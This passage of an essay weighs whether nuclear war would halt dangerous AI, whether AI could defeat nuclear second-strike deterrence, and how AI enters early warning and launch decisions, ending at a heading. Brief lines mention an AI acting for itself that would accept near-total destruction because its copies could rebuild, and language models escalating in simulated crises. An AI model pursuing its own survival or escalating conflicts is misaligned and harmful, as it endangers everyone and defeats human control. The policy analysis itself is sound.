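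Habryka also argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations, so his assumption is closer to how they behave than the opposite extreme is. But caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes that extinction deserves extraordinary moral weight, but one can accept that objection and still give extinction some weight.

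Giving even a little weight to future generations changes the answer considerably. A commenter reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the delay before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. These people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

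The same commenter pointed out that the simplest version of the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would be appalled by the second option, yet it would leave survivors who could have children. The model does not account for that difference, so it is a poor guide to choosing between AI that might kill everyone and a nuclear war that many might survive.

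Häggström also objects that Bostrom mostly measures people's well-being and leaves out what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom answered a similar objection from the AI researcher Jan Kulveit by saying that a patient deciding about surgery can still want someone to analyse the odds, but a patient risks only one life. Häggström would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom does not discuss consent. The government that accepts a 9% risk to save itself would impose that risk on every other country, including many that its nuclear war might have spared.

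## Whether a nuclear war would stop dangerous AI

Yudkowsky assumes that a nuclear war would leave survivors, and anyone who uses Binder's timing model has to guess how often humanity would fail to recover from one. We can't tell from either assumption whether the survivors would go on to build dangerous AI. That depends on how destructive the war was, who fought it, and how the survivors governed themselves afterwards.

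### How many people would die

In *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture at Stanford University, the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon writes that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout would. He thinks environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, close to everyone on Earth.

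Researchers can calculate the deaths from blast and burns fairly easily, but the larger death toll from famine depends on a chain of events. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires send soot into the air. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can block sunlight for years. Crops then fail, and people starve even in countries that no bomb has hit.

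Фокус's *Вогняні бурі, чорний дощ і голод*, a Ukrainian news summary, reports calculations that up to five billion people would starve after a full-scale nuclear war. The number would be lower if less soot rose high into the atmosphere, if countries kept trading food, or if they quickly found foods that need less sunlight.

A smaller war could also do worldwide damage. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, describes a University of Exeter simulation in which a regional war puts five million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The northern hemisphere cools by about 1 °C on average in the first year, and by up to 5 °C in parts of Russia and 4 °C in parts of the United States. The climate stays disturbed for about six years. The simulation starts with the soot already in the stratosphere, so it does not estimate how likely the soot is to get there.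 Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports a model in which a war between India and Pakistan damages the ozone layer as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia.

That step is the main point in dispute. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally do not. Ross suspects the laboratories of defending their own interests. They benefit from a strategy that keeps open the option of striking first, which is less attractive if smoke from the enemy's cities would cause famine in the attacker's country too. The laboratories could still be right about fires, and Ross accepts that many of the uncertainties are real. Modern cities contain different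 materials from those that burned in the 1940s, and Toon notes that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, leaves the dispute open. The committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, but did no modelling itself and did not estimate their results. Fallout was outside its remit. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how people and governments would react. It also criticised earlier studies for assuming that a state would fire its whole arsenal, since about half is more likely. A United Nations panel is expected to publish its own assessment in 2027.

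On current evidence, a large nuclear war would probably kill at least tens of millions of people, and it could kill billions.

### Mass death, collapse and extinction

If a nuclear war killed five billion people, around three billion would remain, about as many as were alive in 1960, but it is uncertain whether they could keep an industrial civilisation running. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, Nick Ritchie of the University of York argues that food, water, energy, trade and finance depend on one another so closely that even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures far from any explosion. Governments would have to cope with all these failures at once. Civilisation could therefore collapse even where most people had survived the bombs.

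A collapse might not be permanent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) points out that civilisations arose independently in several parts of the world, and that survivors would have written records to learn from. But people have already used up much of the most accessible coal, oil and ore, and there has been no completely independent second industrial revolution from which to judge how reliably one happens. The essay quotes Hanson's estimate that survivors could regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years if they could communicate and grow as fast as early farmers did. Shulman thought the risk of never recovering was fairly low even if the war killed the great majority of humanity. A 20,000-year recovery would be brief relative to humanity's long-term future, but nobody now alive would see advanced AI.

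Extinction is much less likely, though estimates differ by a factor of about 600,000. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 1 in 170 billion a year. A 2022 forecast by superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, works out at about 1 in 280,000 a year.

The lower estimate assumes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if the world produced less than about 1,900 calories of food per person per day. The author chose one in a million because a typical mammal species lasts a million years. A critic objected that how long species generally last is weak evidence of how they fare when food runs short. Another compared the estimate to the models that made mass mortgage defaults look practically impossible in 2007. Almost all the risk of extinction may come from something nobody has modelled, so 1 in 170 billion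 is far too confident. The superforecasters' figure is also a guess, but it allows more for unforeseen risks.

### How likely each catastrophe is

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median answer was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, according to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*. Spread over about 20 years, that is roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

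Comparable forecasts for AI are older. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes a 2022 tournament, held before the release of ChatGPT, in which 169 people forecast several kinds of catastrophe. A machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives 3% as the median expert estimate of extinction from AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk also quotes a 2008 survey, now mainly of historical interest.

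| Year | Event | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045 | Specialists 5%, superforecasters 1% |
| 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Experts 3% |
| 2008 | Nuclear war kills more than a billion people | 10% |
| 2008 | Nuclear war causes human extinction | 1% |
| 2008 | AI causes human extinction | 5% |

A war that killed 10 million people would be a far smaller disaster than extinction, so the first two rows don't show that nuclear war is the larger danger. The 2008 survey asked about extinction from both causes, and its respondents thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause it.

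All these forecasts are hard to check, since neither catastrophe has happened. Specialists may have entered their field because they were already worried about the danger they study. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and they have a poor record on AI. Those in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while specialists gave 24.6%. The forecasts also don't estimate how likely an AI catastrophe would be *after* a nuclear war.

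### What a war would do to AI development

A nuclear war could halt the most advanced AI work without killing most of the people who do it. Taiwan's chip factories depend on machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can build. If the power failed or spare parts stopped arriving, even an undamaged data centre would be of little use. A government rationing electricity would probably supply hospitals and water pumps first.

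Other parts of AI would be much harder to destroy. Libraries and computers worldwide hold the published research. Companies have released many capable models that anyone can copy, and some run on a single machine. Survivors would know that such systems are possible and roughly how to build them. They would lack the chips to train larger ones, and perhaps the engineers who know the many unwritten details of chip-making. So war would set back the training of new models much more than the use of old ones.

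The length of the delay would depend on who fought. A war between India and Pakistan would leave the leading American and Chinese laboratories standing, although famine and economic disruption might slow them. A war that devastated the United States, China and Taiwan would remove both leaders in AI and much of their chip supply. Countries outside the war might have the published models and many trained engineers, but they would need years, possibly decades, to replace the chip factories.

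A war between Russia and NATO could affect who controls powerful AI more than whether it is built. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* imagines that such a war destroys the NATO economies and their chip supply chains but spares China, which then dominates the world as powerful AI arrives. The commenter fears that one dictator's values could become permanent.

The essay's author replied that the United States might attack China too, to avoid losing its leading position, and that the chance of a nuclear war leading to permanent AI-backed rule might be below 1 in 100 million this century. That estimate is hard to believe. If the chance of a large nuclear war is even 1%, fewer than one in a million such wars would have to lead to permanent AI-backed rule, and nobody knows enough about post-war politics to claim that.

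### Why a delay is not a reduction in risk

Suppose a war prevented anyone from building superintelligence for 50 years. People would face the same danger afterward unless they had learned how to align AI or had agreed not to build it. During a peaceful pause, researchers could study existing models in working laboratories. After a large war, many of those researchers would be dead, and the others might be needed to restore power or grow food.

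A simple calculation shows how much would have to change. Let *a* be the chance that humanity recovers and builds superintelligence after the war, and *r*₁ the risk of catastrophe when it does. If people would certainly have built it without the war, at a risk of *r*₀, the war lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe only if

*a* × *r*₁ < *r*₀.

With invented values of 20% for *r*₀ and 95% for *a*, the chance of an AI catastrophe falls from 20% to 19% if AI is just as dangerous after the war. The entire reduction comes from the 5% of cases in which humanity never rebuilds enough to make superintelligence. If we count those cases as permanent losses too, the total chance of a permanent loss rises from 20% to 24%. Survivors would have to reduce *r*₁ to about 16% to bring the total back to 20%, and this calculation ignores everyone killed in the war.

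A nuclear war might even make advanced AI arrive more abruptly. If survivors kept improving algorithms while chips were scarce, they could train models much stronger than today's in a single step once they rebuilt large data centres. Developers would then have less experience with intermediate systems and less time to notice problems.

A delay would have some value for people now alive, who might live out their lives before the danger returned. But the war would kill many of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that slower technological progress may give people more time to reflect on dangerous inventions, but that a richer and friendlier world has more people free to think about them and better ways to monitor them.

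### Whether survivors would rush or hold back

In a note to *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt asks whether a nuclear war could be good because it stopped humanity from building dangerous AI. He accepts that this is possible in theory but gives four reasons to think it unlikely. He expects a war to fall far short of killing everyone, and to set the world economy back a long way without destroying most technological progress. He thinks the surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, would have stronger incentives to rush for powerful AI, and would put less effort into proceeding carefully or considering a pause.

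His expectation that many people and most technology would survive is fairly well supported, although under the worst famine estimates only a minority of people would live. If he is right, AI development would probably resume eventually, but it is unclear how soon. If the chip industry took 60 years to recover, the leaders who had fought the war would be dead before anyone could race to superintelligence.

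His predictions about politics are more speculative. The Center on Long-Term Risk offers some support from the history of nuclear weapons, which governments developed during wars or long rivalries. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. India built its weapons after a conflict with China, and Pakistan began its programme after losing a war to India in 1971. Fear made these governments willing to spend heavily and take risks. But none of them had just lost most of its cities and industry, and the United States built its bomb in undamaged factories. The comparison fits a country that stayed out of the nuclear war, or suffered little damage in it, better than one that had to rebuild.

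A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's essay suggested the opposite, that people who had lived through one technological catastrophe might fear another and try hard to prevent it. Cotton-Barratt thought this more plausible after an apparent accident than after a nuclear war. This makes sense, because survivors of a deliberate attack would have an enemy to blame. But a nuclear war could begin with a false alarm. If survivors knew that it had, they might distrust automated systems for generations. Otherwise, each side might go on believing that the other had attacked on purpose.

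Cotton-Barratt found it somewhat more plausible that survivors would create a genuine world government to avoid repeating history. Such a government could restrict AI everywhere, without the rivalry that makes a ban hard to enforce today. It could also build superintelligence without competitors rushing it, but nobody outside could stop it if it made a mistake or became a tyranny.

The aftermath of the Second World War supports both sides. Governments founded the United Nations in 1945 to prevent another such war. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but it could not reach an agreement with the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. Knowing what nuclear weapons had done to two Japanese cities led governments to make a serious effort at cooperation, but it did not prevent an arms race.

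## Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

The argument that the AI race could start a war depends largely on whether AI could take away a nuclear state's ability to retaliate. An attacker might use AI to find submarines, track mobile launchers, intercept the missiles that survived a first strike, or disrupt the command systems that order retaliation. An attacker facing a large arsenal would have to do several of these at once, because each deals with only part of the force.

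### How complete a first strike would have to be

Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so at least one would probably survive to fire. The number eight is hypothetical but plausible for a large navy. According to the Hoover Institution, the United States has fourteen such submarines, and navies usually keep only some of theirs on patrol.

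The attacker's task becomes much harder if the country also has mobile launchers. The last column of the table adds 100 of them, each as likely to be destroyed as a submarine.

| Chance of destroying each target | All eight submarines destroyed | All eight submarines and 100 launchers destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 0.001% |
| 95% | 66% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 92% | 34% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others, but one new sensor might expose a whole fleet. If the sensor had a 90% chance of working, and revealed every submarine when it did, the chance of destroying all eight would be 90% instead of 43%. There would also be a 10% chance that it revealed none of them, and the attacker would face retaliation from the entire fleet. A shared weakness therefore makes both complete success and complete failure more likely.

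Nobody knows how many surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics think a strike that destroyed 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would still be a disaster for the attacker. If China had all of its roughly 620 warheads ready to fire, the surviving 10% would be 62 warheads, enough to destroy most large American cities. The US government has long favoured damage limitation, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, even an imperfect ability to disarm a rival is useful, if only because it makes American threats more believable.

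Deterrence also depends on what the attacker values. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an AI acting for itself might accept even 99% destruction, because its surviving copies could rebuild.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is vast and seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. AI could combine faint clues from sources such as sonar, sensors that detect how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that can pick up surface wakes. Once a submarine had been found, underwater drones could follow it.

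In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, imagines large constellations of radar satellites that would watch the oceans day and night in any weather. Other satellites would use laser pulses to detect submarines as deep as 200 metres when the sky was clear.

There is good reason to doubt that the satellites would work well enough. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, a study in *International Security*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. The only real improvement, a gradual one, came from applying AI to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound. Pimpale himself says only that radar can detect wakes in certain conditions.

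Better software is also limited because a system that responds to fainter signals will raise more false alarms, as Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces*. For example, 50 million square kilometres of ocean contains 500,000 squares measuring ten kilometres on a side. A false alarm in just 0.1% of them would produce 500 false contacts to investigate alongside the eight real submarines. Stefanick adds that the range of passive detection seems to be shrinking despite better processing, because submarines are getting quieter. Warmer water may shorten it further. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that climate change is reducing the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it covers.

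Defenders can make the search even harder by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Drones could also imitate missile submarines and draw pursuers away, according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute. Russia and China also keep their submarines in bastions, areas near home that they guard with aircraft, ships, mines and attack submarines. Stefanick expects new sensors to help protect these areas before they can threaten submarines in distant oceans, because a navy can install and maintain equipment much more easily near its own coast. He thinks missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years.

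Other researchers are less confident. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warn in *Transparent Oceans?* that keeping submarines hidden may become impossible. Asia Times reports a forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, and Chinese articles claiming that a new system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute caution that such a system would need many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on each target's signature. Even if the 5% figure were correct, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of eight submarines survived.

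Public evidence cannot rule out a breakthrough. Horowitz (2026), in testimony on China's undersea programmes, including Transparent Oceans, calls his conclusions tentative because little information is public. Submarines have been vulnerable before. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy thinks the Americans never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, but the Soviets were slow to correct the weakness.

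### Tracking mobile launchers

AI is better suited to finding launchers on land. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software can search them for launchers much faster. Developers can train the software on pictures of the launchers that China has paraded through Beijing.

In most public models of such an attack, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. Frequent sightings would make that area much smaller. Half an hour after a satellite last saw it, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be up to 30 kilometres away, within a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. Five minutes after a sighting, the circle would cover less than 80 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce both areas, but a more recent sighting would still leave less to bombard. Doubling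 the truck's speed would make each circle four times as large, so driving faster is a useful countermeasure.

The defender has other cheap options, such as adding hiding places and sending out decoys that look and move like launchers. In a crisis it could also attack satellites to create gaps in their coverage, though that might make the crisis worse. Even an attacker with excellent AI would need to know that it had seen through every disguise, and it could not check without attacking.

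In Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the most feasible attack doesn't require searching for mobile launchers. Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons during peacetime, so a surprise attack could destroy them at known locations, and only a few submarines would be hidden. This weakness disappears if the defender gets nervous and sends the launchers out, so an attacker would have to build its new weapons without alarming the defender into doing so.

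### Intercepting what survives

After a first strike, a missile shield has to stop only the weapons that survived. AI could help track missiles, pick out decoys, and design lighter and cheaper interceptors.

Today's American missile defense system is far too small to stop a large nuclear attack. By Pimpale's figures, it has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each warhead, it would have about a 96% chance of stopping each one, again assuming independence, but it could engage only 11 warheads and would have about a 63% chance of stopping them all. Better software might raise the accuracy, but even 44 perfect interceptors could stop only 44 warheads, far fewer than one submarine can carry.

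Pimpale therefore imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. They could hit a missile soon after launch, before it released its warheads and decoys, but most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to destroy one North Korean missile reliably. If each additional missile launched from the same place needed another 1,600, 100,000 interceptors could destroy about 60. That might be enough after a very successful first strike, but not if the first strike failed. Modern missiles that accelerate faster would also be harder to stop.

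A defender could try to defeat a missile shield by firing many missiles at once from a small area, adding decoys, or attacking the shield's satellites. It could also use weapons that avoid the shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a reported range of thousands of miles, and a desperate government might try to smuggle a bomb into the attacker's country. Some of these weapons would arrive slowly, but retaliation does not have to be fast to deter an attack.

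### Disrupting command systems

AI's effect on command systems is the hardest to judge, because both the systems' weaknesses and their defences are secret. AI can already find flaws in software, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI could help an attacker confuse or delay a rival's warning systems. AI might also help locate command aircraft and mobile headquarters.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear weapons are fairly primitive devices with no network connection, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed, but governments build several, with different software and radio frequencies, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. An attacker couldn't safely test its malware on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of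 a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to rely on a model of a system it knew only partly.

Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is more likely to delay retaliation than prevent it. Even a short delay could give the attacker time to destroy the victim's silos. Pimpale estimates that a missile fired on a low path from a submarine could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, while leaders would need more than 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. But the victim's hidden submarines could wait out the delay, so the attacker would also have to find them before communications returned.

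Governments can respond by repairing software, adding backup channels and giving commanders orders in advance. Some may also consider automated retaliation, which could defeat an attack on the leadership but would create serious new dangers.

### Why deterrence might survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude from these difficulties that nuclear deterrence will probably survive. An attacker would have to find and destroy several kinds of weapon almost simultaneously, and it could never rehearse the whole operation. The defender only needs to create enough doubt, which it can often do without advanced technology.

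AI could also help the defender create that doubt. Lalwani cites the RAND scholar Edward Geist, who argues that AI could make military deception good enough to offset improvements in surveillance. Geist also thinks even extremely advanced AI may be unable to compute solutions to some of the attacker's problems, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

Their argument also depends on how leaders behave. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese weapon, and then risk American cities on that claim. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders expected the public to reject such a war. This precedent is encouraging but not conclusive, because American leaders then had no Soviet arsenal to fear, while a future leader might think there was only one brief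 chance to disarm a dangerous rival.

### Why a lead in AI might defeat it

Pimpale argues that the cost of countering nuclear arsenals has protected them more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, a nuclear state can overwhelm any shield by building more missiles. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The state with the best AI could then buy satellites, drones and interceptors faster than its rivals could respond.

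His example assumes a larger price drop than his forecast does. In the example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, which is a tenth of the missile's price. A tenfold reduction would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the defender would still spend more than the attacker if each missile took two interceptors to stop.

The tenfold figure is uncertain. Pimpale examined the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28% to 48% of their spending, administration and sales about 21%, and the direct cost of their products and services 31% to 51%. If AI made research, development, administration and sales free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's. For total costs to fall to a tenth, direct costs would also have to fall by roughly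 70% to 80%.

Pimpale's partial answer is that direct costs also include a lot of intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over a small number of units. Military products also involve more paperwork and security checks than civilian ones. Large savings are therefore plausible for some components, but his evidence does not show that they would apply to 100,000 interceptors, which somebody would still have to build, launch, test and replace.

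He also thinks better weapons would make leaders more willing to attack. Warheads that landed within a few metres of a silo could be much smaller and produce little fallout, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. But that estimate applies only if the strike works. If it missed one submarine, retaliation could kill millions of people in the attacker's own cities.

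### Speed, lead and reaction time

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could change their answer, and Pimpale accepts that deterrence has survived because it is hard to defeat. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a leading state could turn better AI into working military systems before its rivals adapted.

Industrial growth matters because a weapon design doesn't threaten anyone until a country has built enough of the weapons. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. A century of progress would then take ten years, and would be complete before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had made its first patrol. This is a thought experiment, and they say nobody can yet project how much AI will speed up science. Even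 if AI did speed it up tenfold, navies would still have to test the new sensors at sea and install them across whole oceans. Pimpale acknowledges that real-world experiments would eventually limit how much AI could accelerate research.

The size of the lead is a bigger problem for his scenario. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, but thinks that even with a sufficient lead in AI, a country would need another two to five years to become able to disarm its rival. If the lead stayed at seven months, China would have AI as good as the United States started with long before the United States could disarm it. China could use that AI to design decoys, quieter submarines and better defences against hacking. His scenario therefore requires the lead to grow to years. He suggests this could happen if laboratories kept their secrets better and strong AI helped to build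 stronger AI. Both are possible, but neither guarantees such a large gap.

How much time a state has to respond depends on what it can see. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites or sensors throughout an ocean, and could start responding while they were being built. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as data centres in space, but spies could uncover a secret that large. Winter-Levy is more worried about a sudden improvement in how AI analyses intelligence that a state already collects, because rivals might not notice it. Such a breakthrough could expose mobile launchers without warning, though it would not by itself provide the weapons to destroy them or stop retaliation.

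Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent may depend on the country. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers it unlikely that the United States could disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, so it might gradually fall behind unless China supplied it with chips and models. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm, since they have fewer weapons and usually fewer ways to deliver them. These judgements are speculative, but they fit the evidence better than a single answer for all nuclear states. A country with many hidden weapons and access to good AI seems likely to keep its deterrent for at least the next decade, but one with a few dozen weapons and no AI industry is less secure.

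### What the winner of an AI race would gain

Goldstein and Salib use this uncertainty to challenge the idea that whoever wins the AI race will rule the world. If nuclear deterrence holds, the winner cannot safely conquer a nuclear rival. If deterrence fails, the race endangers everyone, because states losing their deterrents will take desperate risks to keep them. They argue that in either case, what happens to deterrence matters more than who gets AGI first.

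Even if nuclear deterrence holds, a state with superior AI could still gain a lot. American nuclear weapons did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. Goldstein and Salib think a state with superior AI might win many such conflicts. If China led in AI, for example, the United States could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The leading state might also make a series of small demands, none of which seemed worth a nuclear war. It could misjudge how much a rival would tolerate, especially if the rival's leaders feared for their own survival.

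A supporter of racing could reply that if some country is going to defeat nuclear deterrence, it should be their own. That reply would be strong if the change happened overnight, but if it took several years, the leading country would spend those years facing frightened rivals whose weapons still worked.

The dilemma is less clear-cut if deterrence fails for some countries and holds for others. The United States might become able to disarm North Korea while remaining vulnerable to China. It would then have gained a great deal of power over one enemy without ruling the world, and Chinese leaders would have to consider whether their own deterrent would fail next.

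### Danger before anyone can disarm anyone

Governments can react to a possible weapon years before it exists. A submarine programme takes decades, so a government that waited for proof that its fleet was vulnerable might not be able to replace it in time. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) says that the difficulty of judging how AI affects the military balance is a source of risk, because it shapes leaders' choices.

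Suppose Chinese planners want at least 50 warheads to reach their targets after an American first strike. If they expect to lose half their force to the attack and missile defences, they need 100. If they expect to lose 90%, they need 500, and at 95% they need 1,000. Planners who cannot tell whether future losses will be closer to 90% or 95% have a reason to build for the worse case. American officials would then see an arsenal twice as large as they expected, and might take it as evidence of aggression.

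Raising alert levels, such as by preparing to launch on warning, is quicker and cheaper than building a larger arsenal. Governments that feared cyberattacks might let lower-ranking officers order a launch, and Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) adds that they may require fewer steps for a launch. These measures make a disarming strike harder but increase the danger of an accident. Missile trucks that drive faster crash more often, submarines that communicate less are harder to call back, and an officer who can launch without the president can do so by mistake.

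The Modern War Institute essay notes that the same uncertainty about the nuclear balance may encourage arms racing but also make each side less willing to strike first. Deterrence could therefore survive, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue, while states' efforts to preserve it make the world more dangerous. Winter-Levy acknowledges this danger and compares the likely result to the Cold War.

Leaders' beliefs about how fast AI is advancing therefore matter, as well as its actual pace. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to attack if it believes it will have time to respond to a rival's progress. Lalwani wants officials to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon, since a boast meant to win funding at home could convince a rival that it has little time left.

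A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading state would sign one, arguing that only the weaker side would benefit. But the leader would benefit too if the treaty persuaded its rival to keep launchers in their garrisons and warheads in storage. The leader would have to give up hope of disarming its rival, but that would be a small sacrifice if at least one of the rival's submarines would probably survive the attempt.

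## AI in early warning, advice and launch decisions

A government that prepares to launch on warning has to trust its systems for detecting an attack. AI could make those systems more accurate, but it could also mislead the people who use them or leave them less time to think. Its effect depends on what it is used for between the first sensor reading and the launch order.

### From the sensor to the launch order

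American early-warning systems already detect and track possible missile launches semi-automatically, and AI could help them reject false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect readings that suggest a sensor is broken.

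AI could also combine reports from satellites, radars and intelligence agencies. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced plans for software that would do this and find connections that human analysts might miss.

The wording of a report can affect how people interpret warning signals. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security imagine an algorithm trained to recognise a missile being fuelled. An analyst who sees the label "fueling" may look for more information, whereas the label "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that the evidence may not support.

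Decision-support software assesses information or proposes options, while a person makes the decision. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that commanders under pressure could receive menus of options that leave out more creative solutions. For example, a menu might list three kinds of strike but omit a phone call to the other government. This concern is greater because language models have often escalated in simulated crises.

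Once the president has decided, AI could keep hackers out of the networks that carry the order, or reroute it after an attack has cut some of the links. At the last step, software could launch the weapons itself. No government is known to allow that, although the Soviet Union came close with its Perimeter system.

### What is known about actual use

Governments reveal little about how far they have brought AI into nuclear command. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. A year later, Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so, but he named no systems.

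The clearest public information is about the United States. War on the Rocks (2026) asked Scharre and Depp to update their essay, and they reported that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was still working on using AI to protect nuclear command systems from cyberattack, but it was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. According to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, the admiral in charge of US nuclear forces listed integrating AI and modernising nuclear command among the Pentagon's current projects. It is unclear from this list whether the two projects overlap.

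The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* infers from contracts, government documents and commanders' statements that AI is entering the systems that predict missile launches and identify what to attack to prevent them. If that is right, a wrong prediction could lead to an attack on missiles that nobody was about to fire.

Much less is public about Russia and China. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, calls each country's military use of AI "a well-kept secret". His fellow guest Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, thinks AI has to be used throughout nuclear command and control, especially for early warning, as long as the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

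AI can also affect nuclear decisions without being part of the nuclear command system. Shanahan points out that many ordinary military sensors and networks feed into that system. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about an enemy's troop movements, and the summary might later reach the president's nuclear advisers without any mention of the model. Shanahan thinks this indirect use is almost certain to spread. It is also harder to ban than automated launch, because it may go unnoticed.

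### Two false alarms

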